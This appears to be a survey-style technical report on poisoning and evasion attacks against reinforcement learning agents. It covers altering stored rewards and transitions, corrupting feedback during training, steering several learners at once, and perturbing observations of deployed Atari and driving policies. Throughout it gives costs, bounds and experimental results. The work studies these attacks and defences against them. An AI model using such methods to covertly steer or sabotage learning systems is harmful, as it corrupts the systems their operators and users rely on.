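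In the third problem, a vehicle moves on a plane under a force chosen at each step. The learner has 400 records of the vehicle moving under random forces, which it uses to estimate the vehicle's physics and a quadratic loss (the negative of the reward). It then computes the best controller with a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator. The controller learned from unaltered data drives the vehicle to the point (0, 0), but the attacker wants it to stop at (0, 1).

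All three attacks succeeded. The table compares their costs with the size of the clean rewards, measured in the same norm.

| Problem | L2 cost | L2 size of clean rewards | Ratio | L1 cost | L1 size of clean rewards | Rewards changed by the L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% | 3.27 | 105 | 1 |
| Two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% | 1.05 | 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.65% | 5.44 | 2,088.57 | 10 of 400 |

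In the one-goal grid, the L2 attack lowers rewards along the original route and raises rewards along the attacker's route. The largest change is an increase of 2.139 at the goal. Elsewhere, the changes are largest near the start, because later rewards count for less. Along the original route, the reductions reported by Ma and colleagues shrink by about 10% at each step, from 0.572 to 0.200.

The L1 attack changes only the reward for choosing "up" at the goal, raising it from 0 to 3.27. The agent remains at the goal after arriving, so it expects to collect 3.27 per step forever, which is worth 32.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. This makes arriving sooner so valuable that the agent accepts the two high-penalty cells. Anyone who knew that the goal should give no reward after arrival would spot the altered record immediately.

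L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few records, but not necessarily the fewest possible. To be certain of the minimum, an attacker might have to try different subsets of the data, and there are about 16 quadrillion ways to choose 12 records from 124. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) faces the same difficulty with a related target, the estimate, made from one policy's records, of how well another policy would perform. It uses an approximate solution when the attacker can alter only a fixed share of the records.

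In the vehicle attack, the controller multiplies position and velocity by fixed numbers and adds a constant force. Poisoning left the multipliers almost unchanged but raised the constant vertical force from about 0 to 1.35. The controller already pulls the vehicle back towards zero with a force of 1.35 per unit of height, so the two forces cancel at a height of 1 and the vehicle comes to rest where the attacker wants it.

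The guarantee that every target policy is achievable doesn't extend to the vehicle, because its learner can only produce linear controllers that are optimal for some quadratic loss. The attacker has to pick a target of that form. Ma and colleagues also replaced the exact attack problem with a stricter convex one, so a smaller change to the data than the one they found may achieve the same target.

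The ratios in the table show that the poisoned rewards stay close to the originals overall. Someone who checked only the general level of the rewards would probably not notice the attack. But the ratios are a bad measure of how easily an attacker can change a policy, because they depend on how far the clean rewards are from zero. In the two-state problem, the attack has an L2 cost of 2 and the clean rewards have an L2 norm of 1.41, so the ratio is 141%. Adding 10 to every reward would change neither the agent's decisions nor the attack cost, but the ratio would drop to 9.5%. The vehicle's rewards average about −5, mostly because it drifted away from (0, 0) under the random forces, and this makes the attack look smaller.

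Ma and colleagues checked that the learner adopted the target policy, but they didn't report the harm, meaning how much true reward it then lost. In the two-goal grid, the larger reward at the farther goal partly makes up for the longer walk.

### Changing where actions lead

An attacker can alter transitions as well as stored rewards. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares the two attacks. Altering transitions may be more natural in inventory management, for example, where supply and demand determine the next state. The learner in the paper receives a complete model of the environment and maximizes its average reward per step. The cost of an attack depends on the changes to each state-action pair in the model, so the number of records doesn't affect it, although the results can be adapted to learners that estimate the model from data.

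The target policy has to beat every other policy, and with 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to beat the 100 policies that differ from the target in exactly one state. This keeps the attack on rewards convex, and it always has a solution. Its cost lies between these bounds:

$$\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\chi\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \lVert\chi\rVert_p$$

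The list χ shows how much each non-target action's reward would have to fall if the attacker changed nothing else. The upper bound is therefore the cost of penalizing unwanted actions while leaving target actions unchanged. In the lower bound, α replaces 1 − γ. It measures how much the possible next states overlap for the two least similar state-action pairs. When moves are fully predictable and different actions lead to different states, α is 0 and the lower bound is useless.

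An attacker who can change only transitions may have no way to succeed. In the two-state problem, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0 in both states. An agent that always chooses "stay" receives 1 at every step wherever the actions lead, so no change to the transitions can make "move" the better choice. When an attack is possible, it typically makes the actions the attacker doesn't want lead to the least valuable state.

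Attacks on transitions are also harder to compute. They change how often the agent visits each state, so the attacker's constraints multiply unknowns together and the problem is generally no longer convex. On a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.83 seconds to find the best attack on rewards and 157 seconds to find an approximate attack on transitions. On a chain of four states, attacks on rewards succeeded at every margin tested, though their cost rose with the margin. Attacks on transitions became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.85 in average reward per step.

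*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an extended version of that paper, lets the attacker change both rewards and transition probabilities. In its experiments, a unit change in reward costs 3 and a unit change in probability costs 1. Suppose an action normally leads to a state worth 10 more than the least valuable state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Redirecting the action to the least valuable state lowers its Q-value by 9 and costs 2, because the probability of reaching the original state falls by 1 and the probability of reaching the least valuable state rises by 1. Lowering the reward by 9 instead would cost 27.

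Combining the two kinds of change sometimes gave the attack a much lower cost than using either alone. The lower bound reflects this, falling as the gap between the most and least valuable states widens. The size of the reduction depends on the cost assigned to each kind of change, and these costs were chosen for the experiment.

### Several learners sharing a dataset

One dataset may also be used to train several agents that affect one another, such as vehicles on the same road. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) consider records that contain every learner's actions and a separate reward for each learner. Their attacker makes each target action dominant, the learner's best choice whatever the others do, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how the learners will reason about each other.

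Attacking the learners one at a time can lead an attacker to change data unnecessarily. Suppose two learners each choose option 1 or 2. Both get a reward of 3 if they both choose 1, and both get 0 if they both choose 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose 1 gets 1 and the other gets 2. Option 1 is already dominant, meaning it gives each learner a higher reward whatever the other does, so an attacker who wants both to choose it need not change anything. But a single-learner attack ignores what the other learner did. If the learners usually chose differently in the recorded rounds, option 1 appears to give about 1 and option 2 about 2, so the attacker would alter the data to make option 1 look better.

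Wu and colleagues also allow for learners that take sampling error into account. To steer these learners, the attacker has to make the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of every alternative. With fewer records, these ranges are wider and each reward has to change by more, though the total cost usually falls because there are fewer rewards to change. If rewards must stay within fixed limits, too few records can make the attack impossible. For example, two learners might have three actions each, in an environment with ten states, episodes of ten steps and rewards between −1 and 1. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula guarantees that an attack exists once the data contain roughly 1,200 records of every combination of step, state and joint action. Fewer may be enough, but if even one combination is missing, there are some learners the attacker cannot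 steer.

Ma and colleagues' cost bounds contain only the largest shortfall. For a one-step game with several learners, the L1 cost bounds instead add up the shortfalls for every learner against every combination of the others' actions, then multiply the total by the smallest or largest number of records per combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners, and in the worst case so does the cost.

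The dataset grows along with the cost, which limits the protection this growth provides. In Wu and colleagues' worst case, with three actions per learner, rewards between −1 and 1 and one record per combination of actions, the cost is at least 12 for two learners and 810 for five. The number of stored rewards rises from 18 to 1,215, so the minimum cost per stored reward is two thirds in both cases.

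The attacker can make smaller changes to the dataset if the target actions don't have to be dominant. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023), by the same four researchers, studies two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The target actions only have to form the game's unique Nash equilibrium, a combination from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a one-step game with three actions per player, the rewards must then satisfy 4 inequalities, whereas dominance requires 12. The attack also works when the dataset doesn't include every combination of actions.

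### What the attacker has to know

All these calculations assume a well-informed attacker, though only Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the learning algorithm. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the true environment and relies on the learner finding the best policy for whatever model it receives. Wu and colleagues' attacker needs only a range of models that the learners might consider plausible, but must make larger changes to the rewards because of this uncertainty.

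Some attacks depend on this knowledge more than others. The swap in the two-state problem works at any discount factor, because moving gives a higher immediate reward than staying. The bonus changes only one record, but it fails at discount factors below about 0.31, where the learner would stay in B forever rather than leave for no immediate reward. The bonus would also fail against a learner that clipped all rewards to the range from 0 to 1, but the swap would still work. The single-record attack in the one-goal grid has similar weaknesses, since it relies on one unusually large reward that the agent predicts it will keep collecting after it arrives.

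The problems are also small. The two-goal grid has 124 state-action pairs, the longest chain has 100 states, and four numbers describe the vehicle's state. The attacker can calculate an exact minimum in the grids because the rewards determine the Q-values through linear equations. The relationship isn't this simple with neural networks, and *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead concentrates its changes on records where the learner's prediction errors suggest it is most sensitive.

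## The cost of corrupting a learner while it trains

An attacker who corrupts a learner during training can't work out the smallest set of changes in advance, because the agent generates its training data as it acts. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) gives this as one reason why poisoning is harder here than in ordinary machine learning, where the attacker usually has the whole training set. But live training also helps the attacker, who has to intervene less and less often as the agent learns from the poisoned feedback.

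### Why the total can grow slowly

The usual measure of an online learner's performance is its regret, the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. Many standard algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, often roughly in proportion to √T. Since every poor choice adds to regret, the guarantee also limits how many poor choices the learner makes.

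In their 2020 paper on environment poisoning, Rakhsha and colleagues use this guarantee to bound the attack cost. Their attacker lowers the rewards only for actions outside the target policy, until that policy is the best one. Any departure from it is then a mistake, so the learner's guarantee limits the number of departures. Only departures add to the attack cost, so the total is at most their number times the largest reduction in reward.

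In the two-state problem, the penalty lowers the reward for staying to −1. An agent that always moves collects 0, so each stay adds 1 to the agent's regret. If its regret after 10,000 steps is √10,000 = 100, it has stayed 100 times, and at 2 per stay the attack has cost 200. After a million steps, it has stayed 1,000 times and the attack has cost 2,000. The average cost per step has fallen from 0.02 to 0.002.

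A smaller penalty could cost more in total. If the reward for staying were lowered by only 1.1, moving would still be the better action, but each stay would add 0.1 to the regret. A regret of 100 would then allow 1,000 stays, at a total cost of 1,100.

All this depends on the learner exploring less over time. A common alternative, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a fixed probability at every step (this ε is unrelated to the contamination rate). If that probability is 10% and there are two actions, the agent departs from the target policy on 5% of steps. The attacker's cost in the two-state problem would then average 0.1 per step for as long as training continued.

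Rakhsha and colleagues used a chain of four states to test attacks that could change any reward, including those for target actions. When the learner received a finished model of the environment, these unrestricted attacks often cost much less than attacks restricted to non-target actions. Against a learner still in training, the restricted attacks cost less. Their average cost shrank towards zero, while the total cost of the unrestricted attacks grew in proportion to time.

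### How large each change must be

The total does not show whether any single change is large enough to notice. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacker to changing each reward by at most Δ, and worked out how large Δ must be for an attack to succeed. Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and adjusts one entry slightly after each step.

They first proved that an attacker with cap Δ can shift any Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. To reverse a preference, the attacker has to close the margin by raising one action's value and lowering the other's, so each must move by at least half the margin. The learner is therefore safe whenever

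$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times\text{the smallest margin in any state}$$

The margin in the two-state problem is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so this threshold is 0.05. With a cap of 0.05, the attacker can at best make the two actions tie, by lowering the value of staying from 10 to 9.5 and raising the value of moving from 9 to 9.5.

A second threshold applies to a particular target policy, and it uses the largest gap between the best action and the target action instead of the smallest margin. Suppose the target policy is wrong in two states, with gaps of 0.2 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the cap is below 0.01, the agent learns the correct policy. If the cap is between 0.01 and 0.2, the attacker may be able to disturb some of the agent's decisions but can't make it keep the whole target policy. In the two-state problem both gaps are 1, so the two thresholds are the same.

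An attack certainly exists when

$$\Delta > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\times\text{the largest shortfall of the target action}$$

This gives 0.95 in the two-state problem. The proof uses the same conversion from Q-values to rewards as the upper bound for fixed datasets.

The general results leave the range between 0.05 and 0.95 undecided, but simple arithmetic settles part of it. If the attacker changes the rewards once and keeps them fixed, the two rewards for moving must add up to more than the two for staying. On the clean data their sum is 2 lower, so the attacker has to shift each of the four rewards by just over 0.5.

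| Cap on each change | Outcome in the two-state problem |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | The agent learns to stay, whatever the attacker does |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | No fixed set of rewards works; the theorems don't rule out an attack that varies over time |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | A fixed set of rewards works, though the general theorem doesn't guarantee it |
| Above 0.95 | The general theorem guarantees an attack |

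With a cap of 0.51, for example, the attacker could report 0.51 for moving and 0.49 for staying. But the attacker must then alter the reward every time the agent moves, so the total change grows by about 0.51 per step indefinitely. Penalizing only the unwanted action would make the total grow more slowly, but it requires a single change of more than 1, because the reward for staying has to fall below 0. A strict cap can therefore leave an attack possible but force its total change to grow quickly.

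The two thresholds differ by a factor of 19 here, and would differ by a factor of 199 at a discount factor of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin, which raises both thresholds. Multiplying every reward by ten would also raise them, but it would only help if the attacker's cap stayed the same.

### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

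Zhang and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if each change depends only on the agent's current state, action and next state. An adaptive attacker also sees the agent's current Q-values and can choose a change that has the desired effect immediately.

Suppose the agent in the two-state problem has learned the clean Q-values, 10 for staying and 9 for moving, and each update replaces 90% of the old value. If the agent stays in A and the attacker lowers that reward by 1.12, the value of staying falls to 10 − 0.9 × 1.12 = 8.99, so the agent now prefers to move. The attacker must intervene again as lower future values spread through the table. If each update replaced only 1% of the old value, a single change would have to exceed 100 to reverse the preference at once, which is why fast adaptive attacks need a high cap on each change.

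Adaptive attackers can also lead the agent to places it would otherwise rarely visit. The paper's main example is a chain of five states with a goal at the right end, and the agent starts near the goal. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall in the leftmost state and go right everywhere else. An agent following this policy almost never reaches the leftmost state, so it has little chance to learn the attacker's chosen action there. With 10% random exploration, it steps left 5% of the time and right 95%, so each extra state multiplies the expected time to reach the left end by about 19.

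The paper's Fast Adaptive Attack starts with the most distant target state. It temporarily rewards the agent for going there, teaches it the target action, and then moves on to the next most distant state without disturbing what the agent has already learned.

In runs of 100,000 rounds, a non-adaptive attack with a cap of 0.2 took an average of 9,430 rounds to teach the target policy. With a cap of 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack took 30.4 rounds, and a version improved with reinforcement learning took 13. The adaptive attacks lost their advantage as the cap fell, and at 0.1 they did no better than the non-adaptive ones. All the attacks tested still succeeded at that cap, even though success on this chain is guaranteed only above 0.132.

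A higher cap doesn't necessarily mean more total corruption. During those 30.4 rounds, the first adaptive attacker could change the rewards by at most 30.4 in total, whereas 9,430 rounds at a cap of 0.2 allow up to 1,886. Someone looking for unusually large rewards would have a better chance of noticing the adaptive attack, but much less time to do so.

In theory, the number of rounds an adaptive attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states if the cap is high enough never to restrict the attack, the agent can get around the environment reasonably quickly, as in a grid, and the attacker targets only a few states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by 20, so the bound stays polynomial only if the number of target states grows no faster than about the logarithm of the total number of states.

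Non-adaptive attacks take exponential time in the worst case, and the chain is an example. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened it from 3 states to 12, the time needed grew exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found and only linearly for the adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker would gain less from steering the agent from state to state in an environment where the agent regularly visits every state anyway.

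The adaptive attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* uses the agent's past interactions instead of reading its Q-values. The agent is a network that adjusts to a new task using the rewards it has just received, and the attack takes place at test time. Live reward poisoning can therefore continue after deployment if the system still learns.

### When rewards must stay within a range

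Rangi and colleagues show that when rewards have natural limits, like clicks on the news site, it can be impossible to carry out an attack in which the total corruption grows slowly over training, even for an attacker who knows the environment completely.

Their example has two states and episodes of two steps. The attacker wants the agent to stay in whichever state it is in.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
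|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

An agent that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead moves on the first step and stays on the second, the attacker can lower the move's reward to 0 but no further. The attacker can't change the 0.6 reward for staying in the second state, because that is a target action. The agent still earns at least 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, so moving remains the better choice.

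Overriding actions doesn't work either. If the agent chooses to move and the attacker makes it stay, the agent earns the same 0.25 as if it had chosen to stay, so it has no reason to prefer the target action.

The attack succeeds when the attacker combines the two methods, making the agent stay and reporting a reward of 0. An attempt to move followed by a stay is then worth 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying twice. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination can make any learner with regret of order √T follow any target policy, at a total cost that also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment, because it always replaces any unwanted action with the target action and reports a reward of 0.

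The cost bound is inversely proportional to the smallest average reward for a target action, which must be above 0. In this report's two-state problem, moving earns exactly 0, so even the combined attack leaves a tie. If moving earned 0.01, the attack would work, but the agent would lose very little each time it departed from the target action, so it might keep doing so for a long time.

When rewards are unbounded, an attacker can succeed by changing only the rewards, again with total corruption of order √T. No attack can succeed against every learner with corruption of a lower order. Rangi and colleagues point to an existing algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C² when the total corruption is C. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the algorithm still does almost as well as the best policy on average.

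Sometimes an attacker can't directly change the learner's rewards or actions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls only another agent in the same environment. In its simplest example, this second agent chooses *a* or *b*. The learner gets 1 for making the same choice, 0 for making the other choice, and a fixed reward *r* between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

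The attacker's best option is to choose at random. If it picks a and b equally often, the learner earns 0.5 on average by matching it, so doing nothing is better only if r exceeds 0.5. An attacker able to change rewards could raise r above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues measure cost by how far the second agent departs from its usual behaviour. If that agent normally picks a every time, r is 0.8 and doing nothing must beat matching by 0.1, it has to pick b 30% of the time. It must keep doing so even after the learner complies, because both agents choose at the same moment, so it can't wait to see whether the learner departs from the target policy.

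Even finding out whether such an attack exists is hard in larger environments. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### The price of not knowing the environment

In the 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues, the black-box attacker spreads the cost of exploring the environment over a series of L learners, each training for T steps.

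The attacker replaces the first learners' rewards with coin flips, so every policy earns the same on average. A learner that is guaranteed to find a good policy then has to keep trying everything before it can tell that no policy is better than the others. Once the attacker has estimated the true rewards and transitions precisely enough, it penalizes the remaining learners, making each penalty slightly larger than necessary to allow for estimation errors.

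We can estimate the extra cost for the two-state problem. True rewards are 0 or 1, so a coin flip changes half of them by 1, and an exploratory learner costs about 5,000 over 10,000 steps. A learner under the known penalty costs 200. Suppose three exploratory learners are enough, and ignore the small allowance for errors:

| Number of learners | Attacker knows the environment | Attacker has to explore first | Ratio |
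|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 16,400 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 214,400 | 1.07 |

The number of exploratory learners needed grows only with the logarithm of L, so for a large enough series the average cost approaches that of an attacker who knew everything from the start. However, halving the allowance for errors can require about four times as much data. Rakhsha and colleagues note that an attacker who has watched many other agents in the same environment may be able to skip the exploration.

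Rangi and colleagues object that the exploration cost grows in proportion to T, and that the method can't work with a single learner. Their own black-box attacker estimates rewards but never learns the transitions. To compensate, it assumes that a departure from the target policy leads to the best possible future, and it sets the penalty high enough to outweigh that future.

This caution makes the attacker's changes to the rewards larger. Suppose episodes in the two-state problem last ten steps, the attacker wants a margin of 1, and it knows that average rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent stays on the first step, the attacker reports −10 to cover nine future steps that might each earn 1. On the last step it reports −1. These reports change the reward by 11 and 2, while an attacker who knew the environment would change it by 2 each time. But the number of departures still grows only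 as √T, so the total change grows more slowly than T. The attack needs rewards far outside the normal range, which the attacker on the news site couldn't use.

### Environments that resist attack

The attack failures in the two-state examples come from the environment, since each learner uses an ordinary algorithm with no defences. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* calls this intrinsic robustness and uses a convex program to test for it in linear Markov decision processes. In these environments, a list of numbers called features describes each state-action pair. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them.

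The attacker can change the weights, but this may change the rewards for many pairs at once. The program searches for weights that satisfy three conditions:

- The target action beats every alternative by at least some margin, in every state that the target policy visits.
- The rewards for target actions in those states stay the same.
- The weights stay within a size limit.

If the largest possible margin is positive, the attacker can feed the learner the altered rewards whenever it departs from the target policy. The attacker leaves the rewards unchanged while the learner follows that policy, so the total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the largest margin is negative, the paper proves that no such low-cost attack works against at least one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, which estimates values by least squares and raises its estimates for actions it has rarely tried. If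 the largest margin is exactly zero, the argument covers only the kind of reward change that the program searches for.

Whether a target policy is attackable depends on the policy as well as the environment. On the dial with settings 0, 1 and 2, where the rewards lie on a straight line, the best possible margin for setting 1 is zero. But an attacker who wants the agent to choose 2 can keep the reward at 2 fixed and lower the other end of the line, so setting 2 is attackable.

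For Rangi and colleagues' example with limited rewards, the program gives a largest margin of −0.1, which is the 0.5 from staying twice minus the 0.6 from moving and then staying. An attack could still succeed at a higher cost. If the attacker raised the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to 0.35 and reported 0 for moving, staying twice would earn 0.7 and become the best choice. The attack would then cost 0.2 in every episode that went as planned, or 2,000 over 10,000 such episodes. Intrinsic robustness in this sense means that the cost does not taper off as training continues.

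The paper also describes a black-box attack in two stages. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy while gathering data, then uses the data to work out which penalties will keep it there. Under a fairly long list of conditions, the total cost over T episodes grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 episodes, T^(3/4) is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. If the method fails to find suitable penalties, a different attack might still work.

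The researchers tested the theory on three standard simulated control tasks. They trained a network to find features that make each task approximately linear, ran the convex program on the result, and then carried out attacks lasting up to 20,000 episodes. The target policies were climbing the wrong hill in MountainCar, running backwards in HalfCheetah, and holding a pendulum out sideways instead of upright. For each task, they collected 100 environments that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust.

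| Task | Vulnerable: cost tapered off | Vulnerable: agent adopted target policy | Robust: cost did not taper off | Robust: agent did not adopt target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, with more errors among environments classed as robust. In 12% of the MountainCar environments in that class, the agent adopted the target policy anyway. These errors would matter most to a defender relying on the test.

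The percentages describe the learned linear versions of the tasks. Because training the features involves chance, the same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others, so the experiment doesn't establish that HalfCheetah itself is vulnerable or robust. The paper states that its guarantee may not extend to the original environment. It also compares policies by the distance between their network weights, an imperfect measure because networks with quite different weights can behave alike.

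### Deep learners

Large neural networks rule out most of these exact calculations, but attackers can still use the same idea of penalizing departures. Xu and colleagues tested it on agents learning eight simulated control tasks with six deep learning algorithms, including PPO, SAC and two variants of deep Q-learning. Their attacker knew neither the environment nor the algorithm and aimed only to make the agent perform badly. Depending on the experiment, it could corrupt 0.5% to 20% of the training steps, which would be 5,000 to 200,000 steps in a run of a million.

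One study compared three attacks. The first raises or lowers the reward by a fixed amount at random times, whatever the agent is doing. The second picks a random action for each state and penalizes the agent for taking that action or one close to it. The third also picks a random action for each state, but penalizes every action that isn't close to it, so the agent learns to behave randomly.

The random-time attack did little in most cases. If every episode has the same length, it lowers the expected reward of all policies equally, so their ranking stays the same. The other two attacks usually made the agent learn a much worse policy, although neither was consistently more effective. Teaching the agent to avoid certain actions worked especially well on HalfCheetah with the DDPG algorithm, whereas teaching it to act randomly worked better on MountainCar with dueling deep Q-learning. Xu and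 colleagues explain the difference with mazes. In a maze with one correct path, ruling out a single direction at a crossroads can keep the agent from ever reaching the exit. In an open space, the agent can still get there by a slightly longer route, so making it act randomly is more effective.

The total change within an episode could not exceed the difference between the best and worst possible scores. Xu and colleagues set the cap on each individual change above the average reward range per step, because smaller changes might have had no effect. The attacker had to stop once it reached a limit. They judged each attack by the best policy the agent produced at any point in training, so a temporary dip in performance didn't count as a success. Some attacks failed, for example on LunarLander with dueling deep Q-learning.

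Steering a deep learner to a particular policy is more demanding. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) does this by penalizing the agent in proportion to the distance between its action and the target action. A robot's penalty ranges from almost nothing when it applies nearly the target force to the full amount Δ when it does the opposite. The attacker needs to store the target policy but doesn't have to estimate any rewards.

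Xu and Singh's bound on the total cost is (δ + p) × T × Δ, where δ is the average distance from the best actions that the learner is expected to achieve during training, and p is the probability that it fails to do so. With δ + p = 0.02, a penalty Δ of 5 and T of one million steps, the total is at most 100,000. This is 50 times less than the 5 million for an attacker who changed every reward by 5, but for fixed δ and p the bound still grows in proportion to T. The bound also assumes that the learner can solve the poisoned task efficiently, which nobody can currently prove for most deep learning algorithms. Xu and Singh rely on experiments instead, and report that agents on tasks such as MountainCar and HalfCheetah took actions close to the target ones under limited attack budgets.

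Attackers who know more can choose their changes more precisely. The attack in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* works on deep policy-gradient learners, which adjust a policy directly, and requires no prior knowledge of the environment. Xu and Singh point out that the attacker does need to know the learning algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues applied their adaptive method to a deep Q-network that had already learned to balance a pole and was still training. The attacker could see the network's internal state, which the researchers simplified by letting only the last layer change. Performance collapsed much faster than under a simple attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. Subtracting 1.1 turns the usual reward of 1 per step into −0.1, so the agent eventually learns that it does better by letting the pole fall.

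## The cost of fooling a deployed policy

The cost of evasion has two parts. The attacker prepares the attack once, and researchers measure that work in queries to the victim or in computing time. Carrying out the attack takes further effort each time, usually measured by the number of observations altered per episode, with a limit on the size of each alteration. An attack can require very little by one of these measures and a lot by another.

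### What a false observation can make a policy do

Most papers require the false observation, s̃, to be close to the true one, s, with no number changing by more than ε (here a limit on size, unrelated to the contamination rate). Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe the actions that the attacker can induce as a set:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)=\{a:\ \pi\text{ takes }a\text{ on some }\tilde s\text{ with }\lVert\tilde s-s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

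The most harm that false observations can do then follows from a version of the Bellman equation in which the attacker picks the worst action from this set:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')$$

The clean policy in the two-state problem stays in both states, so the set contains only "stay" and the agent still earns 10. A larger attack budget wouldn't help the attacker, who has no third observation to report.

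Now suppose the policy wrongly moves on some input close to A, but on no input close to B. The attacker can drive the agent out of A once, which reduces the return by 1, but the agent then stays in B for good. The equation gives a worst-case value of 9 instead of 10. To bring the return down to 0, the attacker would need such an input near both states and would have to falsify every observation.

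An attacker can do slightly more against a policy that sometimes acts at random. If the policy moved on 5% of steps in A and 10% in B, reporting B in place of A would double the rate of moves out of A, but no false report could raise that rate above 10%.

An attacker who can override actions, as Liu and Lai's attacker does during training, doesn't face this limit. Replacing "stay" with "move" lowers the agent's reward by 1 each time, in either state. But the agent goes back to staying as soon as the attacker stops, so reducing its reward by a million takes a million interventions.

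### How small the change can be

Gradient methods efficiently find harmful inputs for policies that take images as input. The simplest method Schott and colleagues describe is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's output, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction favours the wrong action. More elaborate methods repeat this step. All of them need the network's weights or a good enough substitute.

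Tiny shifts can work because their effects add up across many inputs. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) used a tolerance of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image's brightness. An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs. If the gap between two actions' scores were a weighted sum of those inputs, with every weight 0.01 or −0.01, shifting each input by 0.007 in the right direction would move the gap by almost 2.

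In that linear example, changing one pixel as far as possible would move the gap by only 0.01. Real networks can be much more sensitive. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) substantially reduced the scores of all four policies they tested on the game Breakout by changing a single pixel, about 0.01% of the input. The L0 and L∞ measures used earlier for rewards apply here to pixels. Qu and colleagues minimize the number of pixels changed (L0), whereas the gradient attack changes all of them and limits the largest change (L∞).

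### Choosing the moment

The Atari attack of 2017 by Huang, Papernot and colleagues altered every frame. Most of that effort is unnecessary. In Pong, for instance, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is at the other end of the screen. Lin and colleagues therefore attack only when the policy strongly prefers one action, which they measure as

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

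The attacker sets a threshold and alters the frame whenever c(s) reaches it, pushing the agent towards its least preferred action. If the agent computes Q-values, softmax converts them to probabilities. For example, Q-values of 10 and 9 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and c is the difference, 0.46. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

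This rule is based only on the current decision. A driving agent may have a stronger preference on a straight road, where a wrong turn of the wheel is easy to correct, than near a bend, where it isn't. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents two attacks that also take later steps into account.

The Critical Point Attack of Sun and colleagues uses a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker simulates the next few steps without interference and then with every short sequence of wrong actions, and compares how dangerous the resulting states are by a measure suited to the task. In the racing simulator TORCS, the measure was the car's distance from the centre of the track, and the attacker tried 200 steering angles per step. The attacker acts only if the predicted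 danger differs from the undisturbed prediction by more than a set threshold.

The Antagonist Attack uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to choose when to interfere and which wrong action to induce. This agent's reward is the victim's loss, and it can attack only a limited number of steps.

| Task | Lin and colleagues' rule | Critical Point Attack | Antagonist Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
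| Pong | 6 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Breakout | 5 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| TORCS | about 80 steps | 1 step | not reported |

On four simulated control tasks, the Antagonist Attack needed between one step (Hopper, a one-legged robot) and five (HalfCheetah).

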